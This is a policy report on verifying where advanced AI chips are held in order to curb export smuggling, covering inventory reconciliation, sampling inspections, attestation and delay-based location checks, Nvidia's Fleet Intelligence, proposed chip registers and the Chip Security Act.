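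For transfers of nuclear material between countries, both governments report to the IAEA, which matches the two reports and asks about any left unmatched. No organization does this for chips. The closest equivalent is the comparison of Chinese and Malaysian trade figures, which used dollar totals and so could not show which shipments were unmatched. Matching chip shipments this way would require Taiwan's records as well as American and Malaysian ones. Malaysia said in November that it was working with Singapore and the United States against smuggling (Teoh 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*), so some of the governments involved are at least in contact.

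Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material in one respect, because they can be counted exactly. Much nuclear material is powder or liquid, which operators have to weigh and sample with imperfect instruments, and some of it sticks in the pipes. A plant that separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could not rule out a loss of 80 kilograms, and the IAEA treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. Its inspectors therefore have to judge whether a gap is larger than measurement error would explain. A count of chips has no such error, and each missing chip has its own number, so somebody could in principle account for every one.

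A laboratory can test whether a sample is plutonium, but identifying a chip by the serial number on its label depends on the label being genuine. The same problem arises with fuel assemblies, the bundles of rods that go into a reactor, which the IAEA tracks by serial number. Baker notes that such identifiers help only if they are hard to counterfeit quickly. Reactor fuel is probably a closer comparison for chips than plutonium powder is, although several percent of a data center's chips can be replaced under warranty each year, which doesn't happen with fuel assemblies.

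Enriching uranium also scatters particles that inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth. Baker finds no obvious equivalent for AI, so a chip that has been removed from a hall leaves no trace there.

Sellers' records are easier to collect for AI chips than for nuclear-related goods. According to Belfield, each item on an international list of sensitive nuclear-related goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. An auditor with sales records from Nvidia and the largest server makers would have the sellers' side of most transactions.

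The IAEA has also decided how much missing nuclear material is serious, but no government has set such a threshold for missing chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Thirty missing H100s would be nearly twice that limit, but only about 4% of the computing power that triggers a license under BIS's November rule. An auditor needs to know which standard applies before deciding how long to search for 30 missing chips.

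Baker found no case of a state diverting a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared plant under the IAEA's standard safeguards. He relied partly on the lack of any mention in his sources, so he could have missed small or well-hidden cases. The same system repeatedly failed to find secret plants, including in Iraq. If chip accounting followed that pattern, it would work well for declared data centers but hardly at all for an undeclared one in, say, Shanghai. The undeclared data center would show up only indirectly, as chips that a seller shipped but no declared facility holds.

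Baker also argues that reports are worth collecting even from people who may lie, because detailed lies are easier to disprove. Syria told the IAEA it had bought a large amount of the mineral barite for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. The IAEA concluded that Syria had very likely been building a secret reactor. Similarly, a chip operator that must declare 22,250 serial numbers, with a source for each, takes a bigger risk by lying than one that only has to declare a total.

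Operators of nuclear plants keep these accounts because national laws and a treaty require them to. No treaty requires the same of data centers.

### Chips in transit, in boxes and with resellers

Even accurate lists made on the same day will differ when chips are in transit, because sellers record a chip when it leaves and operators when it arrives. If a server maker ships 64 eight-chip servers to Johor on September 28 and they arrive on October 9, its list will have 512 more chips than the operator's at a September 30 cut-off.

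The auditor can put such chips into a separate "in transit" account and require proof of delivery by a set date. An air shipment still in transit after a month needs an explanation. Baker's sketch of a treaty on AI chips has a similar rule, which would allow chips only in factories, data centers, storage or disposal sites, or in transit between them for a limited time.

Without a deadline for completing transfers, a dishonest operator could hide a loss indefinitely by recording the missing chips as in transit. It could record 500 diverted chips as moving from Johor to Kuala Lumpur in September, then as moving back in December. Baker also suggests requiring facilities to keep chips for a minimum period after they arrive, so that an operator can't keep telling inspectors that the chips they want to see have just left.

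Operators often receive servers months before the building has the power to switch them on, so the GPU numbers of chips still in their boxes can't yet be read. An auditor should report these chips as "held, not yet read" and give the expected installation date. If 1,200 of the 4,100 chips that arrived in Johor were still in boxes, the auditor would be relying on carton labels for about one in 18 chips across the whole site. Boxed servers deserve more suspicion than running ones, because prosecutors allege that the substitutes in the Supermicro case stood in warehouses. An auditor could test them directly by opening a few boxes and connecting the servers to a portable power supply.

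Resales can make almost an entire inventory look wrong. If a server maker sold 300 servers to a distributor in Singapore, and the Johor operator bought them from a second dealer in Kuala Lumpur, the operator would not appear in the server maker's file. All 2,400 GPUs would appear to be in the facility without ever having been shipped there. To account for them, the auditor would need resale invoices with serial numbers from both the distributor and the dealer. If either had recorded only "300 servers", the auditor could not prove that these were the same machines, though a matching date and model would make it likely.

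It is often better to account for all the chips a reseller bought than to check one data center's inventory. Suppose a distributor bought 5,000 chips, operators can show that they hold 4,200 of them, and 500 are in the distributor's warehouse. The other 300 went to somebody who has not come forward. Only the maker can start this search, because it knows all 5,000 serial numbers. If a shell company bought the missing chips and then closed, there is no operator's list to match, but the maker can still keep the 300 serial numbers on a watch list in case one comes in for repair or appears in a loan filing.

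### How ordinary errors can bury a real loss

If 1% of the expected entries at Johor are wrong, the match produces about 220 false alarms, which would take one person about two weeks to resolve at 20 minutes each. A company with more than $700 million of chips can afford that, but few operators will do it for an inventory difference of 0.14% unless a lender or a regulator insists. If the auditor stops after the easy cases, the 30 real losses are likely to be among the unresolved ones, because a thief has no reason to help resolve them.

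The auditor is more likely to find missing chips by looking for clusters before checking the list item by item. Typing errors usually affect single chips scattered across the site, while thefts and diversions tend to involve whole servers, one delivery or one storeroom. Sorting the 220 by server, purchase order and last network report would put the three missing servers near the top.

In the Johor balance, the operator attributed 40 chips to clerical errors, and the sellers' files supported that explanation. If no supporting documents had been needed, the operator could have explained away the last 30 chips as data entry errors too. Each explanation should name the serial numbers it covers and, where possible, cite a document from another company. A difference without such a document should stay in the unaccounted-for line, even if a clerical error is the likely cause.

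Shortages from theft also add up over time, while honest mistakes generally should partly cancel out, because careless entries sometimes add chips to the database and sometimes omit them. If the Johor facility came up 30 chips short every quarter for two years, with no surpluses, it would have lost 240 chips worth about $8 million, although no single count would have been off by more than 0.14%. Auditors would notice the pattern only if they carried the missing serial numbers forward from one count to the next. Some operators instead correct the database after each count, which simplifies the accounts but erases the pattern.

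## How can an inspector tell that the recorded chips are really there?

Reconciliation produces a list of the serial numbers that should be in a building. An inspector then has to compare the list with the hardware, but a site with 20,000 chips has far too many to open and read one by one. The inspector can instead check a random sample, read the chips' identities electronically, or leave monitoring equipment in place until the next visit.

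### How many chips to check

Suppose a site should have N chips, d of them are gone, and the inspector checks n chips drawn at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one missing chip is

1 − C(N−d, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain only chips that are still there.

If 1,000 of 20,000 recorded chips are missing, an inspector who picks 59 chips at random from the records has a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing. Each pick has about a 95% chance of being a chip that is present, and the chance of that happening 59 times in a row is just under 5%. Detecting smaller losses with the same confidence takes much larger samples.

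| Chips gone out of 20,000 | Sample needed | Missing chips expected in the sample | Labelling errors expected in the sample, at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 59 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 200 | 296 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 2,781 | 3 | 14 |

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes random inspections of this kind at data centers as a way to enforce rules on AI training. Under this proposal, the inspector first confirms that the chip has the requested serial number, which shows that the owner has not secretly resold it. The inspector then reads a log of what the chip has been running and looks for signs of tampering. The owner could also send the chosen chips to a neutral site, which would keep inspectors out of the data center.

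Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, a sample of 59 chips would take one person about three weeks, and a sample of 2,781 would take nearly three years. Checking only the chips' identities should be much faster, because an inspector connected to a server can read the IDs of all eight GPUs at once.

It is therefore natural to sample servers instead of chips, but the number to check depends on how the chips went missing. If 1,000 chips left in 125 complete servers, the inspector would need to check 58 of the site's 2,500 servers for 95% confidence. If a thief took one chip from each of 1,000 servers, checking six servers would be enough. Diversion usually involves complete servers, so it is safer to plan for the larger number.

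The formula works only if every chip is equally likely to be selected, and an operator that picks the sample will pick chips it has. The inspector should therefore draw serial numbers at random from the seller's list, after correcting it for known repairs and moves, and reveal them only on site. An operator that learned the 59 numbers a week early would need false labels for only the three or so missing chips among them, instead of all 1,000 that are missing.

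If the inspector draws a replacement whenever the operator says a chosen chip is out for repair, a dishonest operator could record all 1,000 missing chips as out for repair and never fail a check. The inspector has to keep the original chip in the sample until the maker's return file accounts for it.

Honest mistakes can also look like missing chips. If 0.5% of the labels or entries are wrong, an inspector who samples 59 chips and treats every mismatch as a violation would accuse an honest operator on about one visit in four. In the sample of 2,781, the inspector would expect about 14 errors and only three missing chips, and would have to investigate all 17 mismatches to find out which were which. Four mismatches among 59 would be much more worrying, because errors alone would produce that many only about once in 4,000 visits.

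Several small visits can replace one large one if the missing chips stay missing. A sample of 59 has a 45% chance of detecting a loss of 200 chips, but four independent samples of 59 together have a 91% chance. Repeat visits would also make it harder to borrow servers for an inspection.

### A label, a reported number and a signed reply

The value of checking a sample depends on how reliably the inspector can identify each chip. The printed label is the weakest means of identification. It can show that an object with the right number is present, but anyone with a printer can copy a label, as allegedly happened with the substitute units in the Supermicro case. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to examine labels for tampering and to test whether the equipment works.

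A serial number reported by software is better evidence, because the inspector normally needs a working GPU to get one. But the operator controls the server and could alter the software to return whatever number the inspector expects. The inspector can make this harder by starting the server from their own drive, with a clean operating system and driver. Even then, the number may identify the board rather than the processor on it.

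The processor has a more durable identifier of its own. Cankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* describes a number that the factory burns into tiny fuses on the silicon. The number stays with the processor if a repairer moves it to another board. Somebody could blow more fuses, but changing the number to a chosen value would mean opening the package and rebuilding the circuit with a focused ion beam. Laboratories can check whether somebody has opened and resealed a package. The software that reads the number still needs to be trustworthy.

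Attestation deals with that problem by using a secret key inside the chip. The verifier sends the chip a random number, called a challenge. The chip signs a reply to it, along with measurements of its firmware, and the verifier checks the signature against a certificate from the maker. Because the number is new each time, an old reply will fail.

| Identity | What a match shows | What it leaves open |
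|---|---|---|
| Printed label | A part with that number on it is present | A copied or moved label, or a dead unit |
| Serial number reported by software | The server returned that number | Altered software, or a different processor on the board |
| Attestation | A genuine chip holding that key answered the challenge | A chip elsewhere answering over the network, or a stolen key |

The inspector also has to connect the key to the shipment record. If the seller's list has only serial numbers, the maker needs to supply a file that matches each certificate to a serial number.

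A valid signature doesn't show where the chip is. A server in Johor could forward the challenge to an H100 in Shenzhen and pass back a genuine reply. An inspector in the room can prevent this by disconnecting the server from the network during the test and collecting the reply directly.

Shavit notes that hardware security experts generally expect that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its attestation. He still thinks inspection would deter this, because most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide, especially if the package shows signs of tampering. Occasional physical inspections therefore make all the remote replies more credible.

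Support for attestation varies among current data center chips:

- **Nvidia Hopper (H100 and H200):** the chips support attestation, and researchers have used it in a location test on H100s. Nvidia's own monitoring service does not offer it for this generation.
- **Nvidia Blackwell (such as the B200 and GB300) and Vera Rubin:** the chips support attestation, and so does the monitoring service.
- **AMD Instinct:** Shavit lists AMD among the companies that agreed to adopt Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that protects its keys. That agreement doesn't establish which Instinct models can answer a challenge now, so an inspector should ask AMD for a demonstration on the exact model.

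The gap for Hopper matters because H100s made up much of the early smuggling, and owners will probably keep running them for years.

### Seals and cameras between visits

An inspection establishes only which chips were present that day. Nuclear inspectors use seals and cameras to tell whether anyone has moved or opened something since they last measured it. Similarly, if an inspector has checked all eight GPUs in a server and put a numbered seal on the case, the next inspector can check the seal instead of the GPUs.

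Repairs make seals awkward for running servers. At the middle failure rate estimated earlier, technicians at a site with 20,000 GPUs would replace about 660 a year, and would have to break the seals on up to a quarter of its 2,500 servers. Every broken seal would need a repair ticket and another inspection. Seals suit boxed servers better, because nobody has a reason to open the box before installation. An inspector could test a few boxed servers at random, seal the rest, and return when the operator is ready to install them.

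Cameras can watch a storeroom or the exits of a hall. The IAEA puts its cameras in containers that reveal tampering. It can also pair video with laser scanners that detect movement across a virtual boundary around the guarded items, so a cheat would have to defeat both. Avellar suggests similar arrangements for AI chips, with each camera in view of another and a certificate in each camera's hardware to show which device recorded the footage. IAEA-grade cameras are not sold commercially. Avellar identifies one ordinary security camera with suitable security hardware but could not confirm that it records its location and the time.

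Live video is cheaper without fixed cameras. In the version Avellar describes, an employee carries a camera through the data center while an auditor chooses the route, asks to see particular racks and has the employee hold up a code. Unpredictable requests make it harder to pass off a recording as live video, but they are less effective against software that can generate video in real time, which Avellar considers a significant threat.

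Camera footage shows the cases but not the chips inside them. A thief could remove GPUs during a repair and carry them out in a box marked as failed parts, and the footage would look routine unless somebody compared it with the repair tickets.

Electricity use is another continuous signal. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers facility power monitoring usable now for coarse checks. A site with 2,500 eight-GPU H100 servers would draw about 25 megawatts at full load. Removing 125 of them would cut that by about 1.25 megawatts, a 5% drop that ordinary changes in workload could easily hide. Power readings are better at exposing a nearly empty site, as they might have done in the Supermicro case.

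### Timing a chip's reply

Attestation can also provide evidence of a chip's location if the verifier times the reply. In delay-based location verification, a landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the challenge. Light in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the challenge came from a chip no more than 1,000 kilometers away.

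Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a signal takes at least 26 milliseconds to travel there and back over fiber. If a landmark server in Singapore received a chip's valid reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip could not be in Shenzhen. Satellite positioning, which phones use, would be more precise, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that the signals often fail to get through a data center's walls and that a smuggler could fake them.

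Timing gives a maximum distance, and the actual distance is usually shorter because internet routes are indirect, equipment along the way adds delay, and the chip needs time to sign. If signing took 20 milliseconds and the verifier made no allowance for it, the estimated maximum would grow by 2,000 kilometers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists converting delay into distance and combining estimates from several landmarks among the main technical problems. It suggests using data about the network as a further check.

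The method is accurate enough to distinguish countries that are far apart. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes it as much less precise than satellite positioning but good enough for export enforcement. That is plausible for Malaysia, which is far from China. But a data center in Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from the Chinese border, a difference of about two milliseconds, which ordinary network delay could exceed.

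*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a small trial that measured round-trip times to a rented GPU machine from measurement points around the world and tested the results against the true site and 11 decoy data center locations. The timings were consistent with the true site and ruled out nine of the decoys, but could not exclude the other two. Of the 169 measurement points that responded, one reported a reply faster than physically possible, apparently because its operator had registered the wrong location. The method discarded that point because it disagreed with the others.

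The trial's results are encouraging on ordinary network noise, but a landmark with a false address would be a serious weakness if an adversary had placed it there. The trial also tested only one true site, and nobody was trying to cheat.

Researchers have built a rough prototype of a location verification system on Nvidia H100s. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that it used servers from Google's cloud as landmarks, so a full system might not need many new machines. IAPS estimates that the firmware would cost under $1 million to develop and that 100 to 500 landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. If the system covered a million chips, the landmarks would cost at most $12.50 per chip each year.

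Avellar describes several ways an operator could try to cheat. Sending the reply by a roundabout route adds delay, which only makes the chip seem farther away, so it can't support a false claim to be near a landmark. Fast private links could make a distant chip seem closer than it is if the verifier assumes ordinary internet speeds. The verifier can prevent this by using the physical speed limit instead, though this produces a larger circle on the map. Taking over a landmark would defeat the check completely, so the landmarks need as much protection as the chips' keys.

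The larger weakness is that a chip can't reply if it is in a box, switched off or disconnected. Smugglers often divert servers before anyone installs them, when the check would produce no reading. The verifier can still ask why a chip shipped six months ago has never replied. But honest operators also keep servers in boxes while they wait for power, so a missing reply alone is not evidence of smuggling, but it does call for a phone call and perhaps a visit.

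### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a commercial service that does some of this. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends Nvidia's cloud service an inventory of the GPUs, with their power use, temperature, utilization, errors and software versions. The operator can see them for each site on a dashboard. Nvidia says the agent only reads data and can't change the server's settings. The agent's code is public and the service is free.

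On Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the service also runs attestation, daily or on demand. Each GPU signs measurements of its firmware, and a second Nvidia service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. A pass shows that the chip is genuine and its firmware is unmodified, but not that the buyer was entitled to it. For an H100, the report relies on information from the server's software, which is weaker evidence because an operator could alter it.

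The service can also estimate location. Outlook Business's *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*, citing Reuters, describes a tool that estimates which country a GPU is in from attestation data and the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* compares the tool's accuracy to that of an internet address lookup, which usually gets the country right but often gets the city wrong.

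Fleet Intelligence was optional when Nvidia announced it in December 2025, and it became generally available in 2026. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require the service for "neocloud" providers, companies that mainly rent out AI chips, outside the United States. Nvidia described the service as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had already reported that cloud providers there must join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners. The service apparently remains voluntary for other customers.

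Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. That is fewer than the 136,000 chips Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. The covered GPUs probably provide around 1% of the world's AI computing power. The number should rise if Nvidia enforces the new requirement, but in the announcement Nvidia gave no deadline and didn't say what happens to a customer that removes the agent.

Nvidia has the most leverage over companies that want more chips or official partner status. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes an executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server seller with a base in Malaysia, who would gladly install the tool if that helped his customers get approval. A shell company that plans to make one purchase and disappear has no such incentive, and a data center in China would leave the tool off its smuggled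 servers.

The service might therefore be most useful for listing chips that have never reported or have stopped reporting. Nvidia could compare that list with its sales and warranty files and ask the buyers about those chips. It would be better if BIS also received the list, since Nvidia has an interest in keeping its customers buying.

### How IAPS ranks the methods

Avellar's study covers checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. The ones that concern location are:

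| Method | Rated effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Cost, and staged equipment |
| Random return request | High | Relatively invasive | BIS must know who holds each chip |
| Delay-based location check | High | Not invasive | No reply from a chip that is boxed or off |
| Remote video from fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, during setup | Fake video |
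| Video walkthrough | Medium | Relatively invasive | Staging |
| Tracing export documents | Low | Not invasive | Forged papers |

The ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measured detection rates. They recommend combining continuous timing checks, periodic video checks, and visits for risky exports or unexplained results. BIS, the exporter or an outside auditor could do the work, although BIS has no system for accrediting such auditors.

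The least familiar method is the random return request, in which BIS would pick serial numbers and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would check the chips and send them back. Avellar expects little extra disruption because operators already remove failed GPUs. She cites a replacement rate of about 0.45% a year among 1,056 A100s and H100s on the Delta supercomputer, which is below the 1% to 9% estimated above for large training fleets. To limit downtime, BIS could lend owners substitute chips from a reserve.

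Returning a chip lets trained staff examine it, including its packaging, without entering the data center. The deadline is weaker evidence than it seems, because a smuggler could fly a chip from Shenzhen to Singapore in an afternoon and hand it to a courier there. The smuggler would first have to get it back from the buyer, which would be hard if the chip were running in someone else's cluster. On an NVL72, the owner might have to send a whole four-GPU tray. Embassies would also need secure storage and trained staff, so Avellar suggests starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

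I would rank the return request above the timing check for boxed or stored chips, because an owner can mail in a chip that has never been switched on. For running chips I would rank the timing check higher, since they can respond to a landmark every day at almost no cost.

### Back doors, secrecy and false alarms

Nvidia has opposed building controls into its chips on security grounds. In August 2025, after Chinese authorities had questioned the security of its chips, it argued that a kill switch or back door would give hackers a way in, and said "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025).

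In a location check, a verifier asks a chip to sign a message and measures the delay. This gives the verifier no power to turn the chip off. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports location checks, argues that they would only extend the attestation that cloud companies already use and would add no hardware vulnerabilities. This argument is mostly persuasive, but new firmware can contain new bugs even if the hardware stays the same. Independent researchers should be able to inspect the code, as they already can for Nvidia's agent.

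Foreign buyers may object even if the design is secure, because an American company would be collecting information about their data centers. Transformer describes the fear that these buyers would turn to Huawei or other Chinese suppliers, though it adds that those suppliers remain far behind in quality and scale. A location check alone would disclose little, since it doesn't reveal a chip's exact position or the data it is processing. Fleet Intelligence discloses more, including utilization figures from which Nvidia could learn how busy a cloud company is. The company may reasonably want to keep that from a supplier. A version for export control could send only the signed identity and the timing.

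Baker's history of nuclear inspections gives some reason to think that concerns about secrecy can be overcome. Nearly every country agreed to disclose the locations of its nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept their missiles. But those governments negotiated the terms and could see what they got in return. A Malaysian cloud company has less say over conditions that Nvidia or BIS sets.

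In July 2025, trade associations including the Semiconductor Industry Association asked Congress for a technical review before it passed any bill mandating location checks. Critics pointed out that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years. Supporters answered that the chips already contain the key and that a firmware update might take as little as six months. Nvidia has since released a service that estimates location, which shows that the basic idea can work on its newer chips, but the service is still unproven against a determined cheat.

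Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as IAEA safeguards do, because making it impossible is unrealistic. By that standard, a timing check is good enough if it makes large-scale cheating difficult and likely to leave traces that an inspector can find, even if some intelligence agencies could defeat it.

Reliability would then depend on how officials handle ordinary failures. If the system covered a million chips and 0.5% missed their replies in a given month, 5,000 chips would need an explanation, nearly three times the number of end-use checks BIS makes in a year for all products. Software could automatically retry those chips and ask operators to explain any that still didn't reply. Officers could then concentrate on whole servers or deliveries that stopped replying at the same time.

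## Should there be a shared register of AI chips?

An auditor who wants to check a data center's inventory against the lists kept by chip makers, server makers and resellers has to ask each company separately. A chip register would combine those lists in a shared database of who holds each advanced AI chip and where it is. No government is known to run one.

### Who would report, and what

*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, a 2023 CNAS working paper by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, proposed that BIS run a register of controlled chips and that companies report when they possess, transfer or decommission one. BIS would inspect randomly chosen chips to check that they were at their registered locations. An operator in Johor with 50 new servers would file a report when they arrived, another if it sold ten of them, and another for each failed GPU it destroyed.

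*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues, proposes an international register to which chip makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer. Each chip would have a unique identifier. The Johor operator would report nothing unless it resold chips. That would spare operators a lot of paperwork, but scrapped chips would stay on the register indefinitely, along with any that smugglers had taken.

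Belfield then built the idea into a plan for a treaty among the countries that make advanced chips. The register could begin with reports from only six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) and cover individual chips later. These six are easy to regulate, but reports from them alone would do little to catch smugglers. The Supermicro, Megaspeed and Shanghai cases all involved server makers or a small cloud company, none of which is on the list. A register limited to the six would have shown Nvidia's sales to Supermicro but no later transfers.

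Belfield's next stage is a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for each chip. If a chip is diverted, the last holder on record is held responsible, so every company has a reason to vet its buyers and report its sales promptly. Auditors would visit a random selection of companies, from chip factories to data centers. The weak point is shell companies, because a distributor could report selling 300 chips to a firm that exists only on paper, and responsibility would pass to someone who can't be found. A transfer should therefore count only once the buyer has confirmed it, and a seller that ignored warning signs should stay liable.

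| Proposal | Who reports | What they report | Level | Who sees the data | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fist and Grunewald (2023) | Companies that hold the chips | Possession, transfer, decommissioning | Chip | BIS | Presumably those in the EAR |
| Sastry and colleagues (2024) | Makers, sellers and resellers | Every transfer | Chip | Governments, through an international register | None specified |
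| Belfield (2024) | The same, starting with at least six companies | Transfers, from factory to destruction | Company transfers first, chips later | The United States and its allies | Latest holder is responsible for a diverted chip |

BIS could enforce a register under the EAR with its existing penalties. It can impose an administrative penalty of roughly $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For 1,000 chips at Megaspeed's average price, the maximum would be about $68 million. That would worry a real cloud company but not a shell company with no money to pay it.

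Building the database should not be hard. Ansari rates chip registers as near-term, which means that they need engineering work but no fundamental research. It helps that fewer than two dozen factories could make chips below 14 nanometers in 2023, so there are few places where somebody would have to assign the identifiers. Ansari also discusses two refinements:

- Physical unclonable functions identify a chip by tiny differences that arise in manufacturing. They should be harder to copy than a printed number, but their security needs more research.
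- A blockchain would make old entries hard to rewrite. It would preserve a false entry just as well as a true one.

Ansari rates trade data analysis as already usable, citing work that looks for smuggling routes in customs codes 8542 and 8419. Nvidia's cards and servers are apparently shipped under other codes, so anyone looking for diverted servers would have to adapt the method.

### The bill that comes closest

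As of December 5, 2026, no US law requires companies to track AI chips after export, but the Chip Security Act would. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill, lists Representative Bill Huizenga and Senator Tom Cotton, both Republicans, as the lead sponsors and Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat, as co-lead. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0, according to Legis1.

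The bill introduced in May 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced chips support location verification before anyone exports, reexports or transfers them abroad. An August 2025 version posted by the House Rules Committee (2025) allowed a year and called for technology that is "feasible and appropriate" when the law takes effect. License holders would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. The original text went further and allowed, but did not require, the department to record each covered chip's location and current end user, which would effectively be a register.

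Late-2026 descriptions of the bill are looser. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, lists facility inspections, written company statements and location signals as possible ways to comply. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes a choice between location tracking and inventory monitoring. The bill's effect would depend heavily on which of these the Commerce Department accepted. Written statements would add little to the pledge that Gigabyte already requires from its customers, while inventory monitoring with serial numbers would amount to a register.

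The bill's best chance is the National Defense Authorization Act, a defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House approved its version 216–212 in July, a week after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version to protest the war in Iran (Lee 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three chip bills to the defense bill. Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one needed and says the final text could appear within days.

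The other two bills are the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, expects all three to pass by the end of the year. Brendan Steinhauser of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI gives at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65% chance of passing, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Passage looks likely, but the Commerce Department would still have to write the rules.

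The Senate has separately passed a bill to reward people who report chip smuggling, according to California Insider's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling*. These rewards would complement a shared register, because a warehouse worker could report a shipment that no database has flagged.

### What Huang told the Senate

Jensen Huang testified to Scott's committee on the same day. He said he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. He also said Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. Asked why Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, he said Nvidia's inspections had left the impression that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes".

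McGuire reports that senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed and got evasive answers. Huang argued that he couldn't be held accountable for whom his customers sold to. His answers show that Congress depends on the seller for a figure that a register would have given it in minutes. They don't prove that Nvidia lacks the number, because he may have been cautious about the criminal investigation.

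The industry publicly calls tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as the Semiconductor Industry Association wrote in March 2026. Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when asked about his account. The trade associations also want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before any mandate. The CAIS Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can validate a system at that scale without deploying it. A mandatory trial in two or three countries would be one way to solve this.

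All of this concerns location checks, which require chips to respond. A register only requires companies to file lists, so the technical objections apply much less to it.

### How the United States traces guns

Since 1968, US law has required gun makers and importers to put a serial number on every gun, and dealers must record each gun they buy and sell. The EAR's serial-number rule for exported firearms, section 762.2(a)(11), is a small addition to this system.

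The United States has no central register of guns or their owners, and Congress barred the government from setting one up in 1986. When police recover a gun, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) asks the maker which wholesaler bought it, the wholesaler which shop bought it, and the shop who bought it. Each has 24 hours to answer. The ATF receives more than 600,000 trace requests a year and identifies a buyer in about three-quarters of cases. It can finish an urgent trace within a day, but a routine one often takes a week or more.

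A gun trace in the United States usually ends with the first retail buyer, because much of the country lets private owners resell guns without keeping a record. Chips have the same problem. Gigabyte could name the Malaysian customer that bought the Shanghai rack, but not the next holder.

Makers and dealers bear most of the cost through their ordinary bookkeeping, and there seems to be no official total. A central register can be expensive. In 1995 Canada's government expected a new firearms register to cost taxpayers about C$2 million after fees. By 2002 the auditor general was projecting that the firearms program would cost more than C$1 billion by 2005. Canada scrapped the part that covered ordinary rifles and shotguns in 2012.

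The Canadian program covered roughly seven million guns, so it cost about C$140 (around US$100) per gun. That is a large sum for a rifle, but about 0.3% of the price of a $34,000 chip. A chip register should also be easier to run, since Canada had to process forms from about two million individual owners, while chip sellers are companies that already have the data in electronic form.

### How the United States traces prescription drugs

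The Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 is a closer model for chips, because it follows each package through every company that owns it. The barcode that the manufacturer prints on each package gives the product code, serial number, lot and expiry date. Whenever the package changes hands, the seller sends the buyer an electronic record. Companies keep their own records for six years and must produce them quickly if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is investigating a suspect drug.

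The US system for tracing drug packages took 13 years to build. Congress set a deadline of November 2023 for electronic tracing of every package. The FDA delayed enforcement for a year to avoid drug shortages while companies fixed their data connections, then gave each part of the industry its own extension. Large manufacturers had until May 2025 and small pharmacies until November 2026. Equipping one packaging line to print and check the tracing codes commonly cost several hundred thousand dollars. Chip makers have already done the equivalent of this step, because their products have serial numbers.

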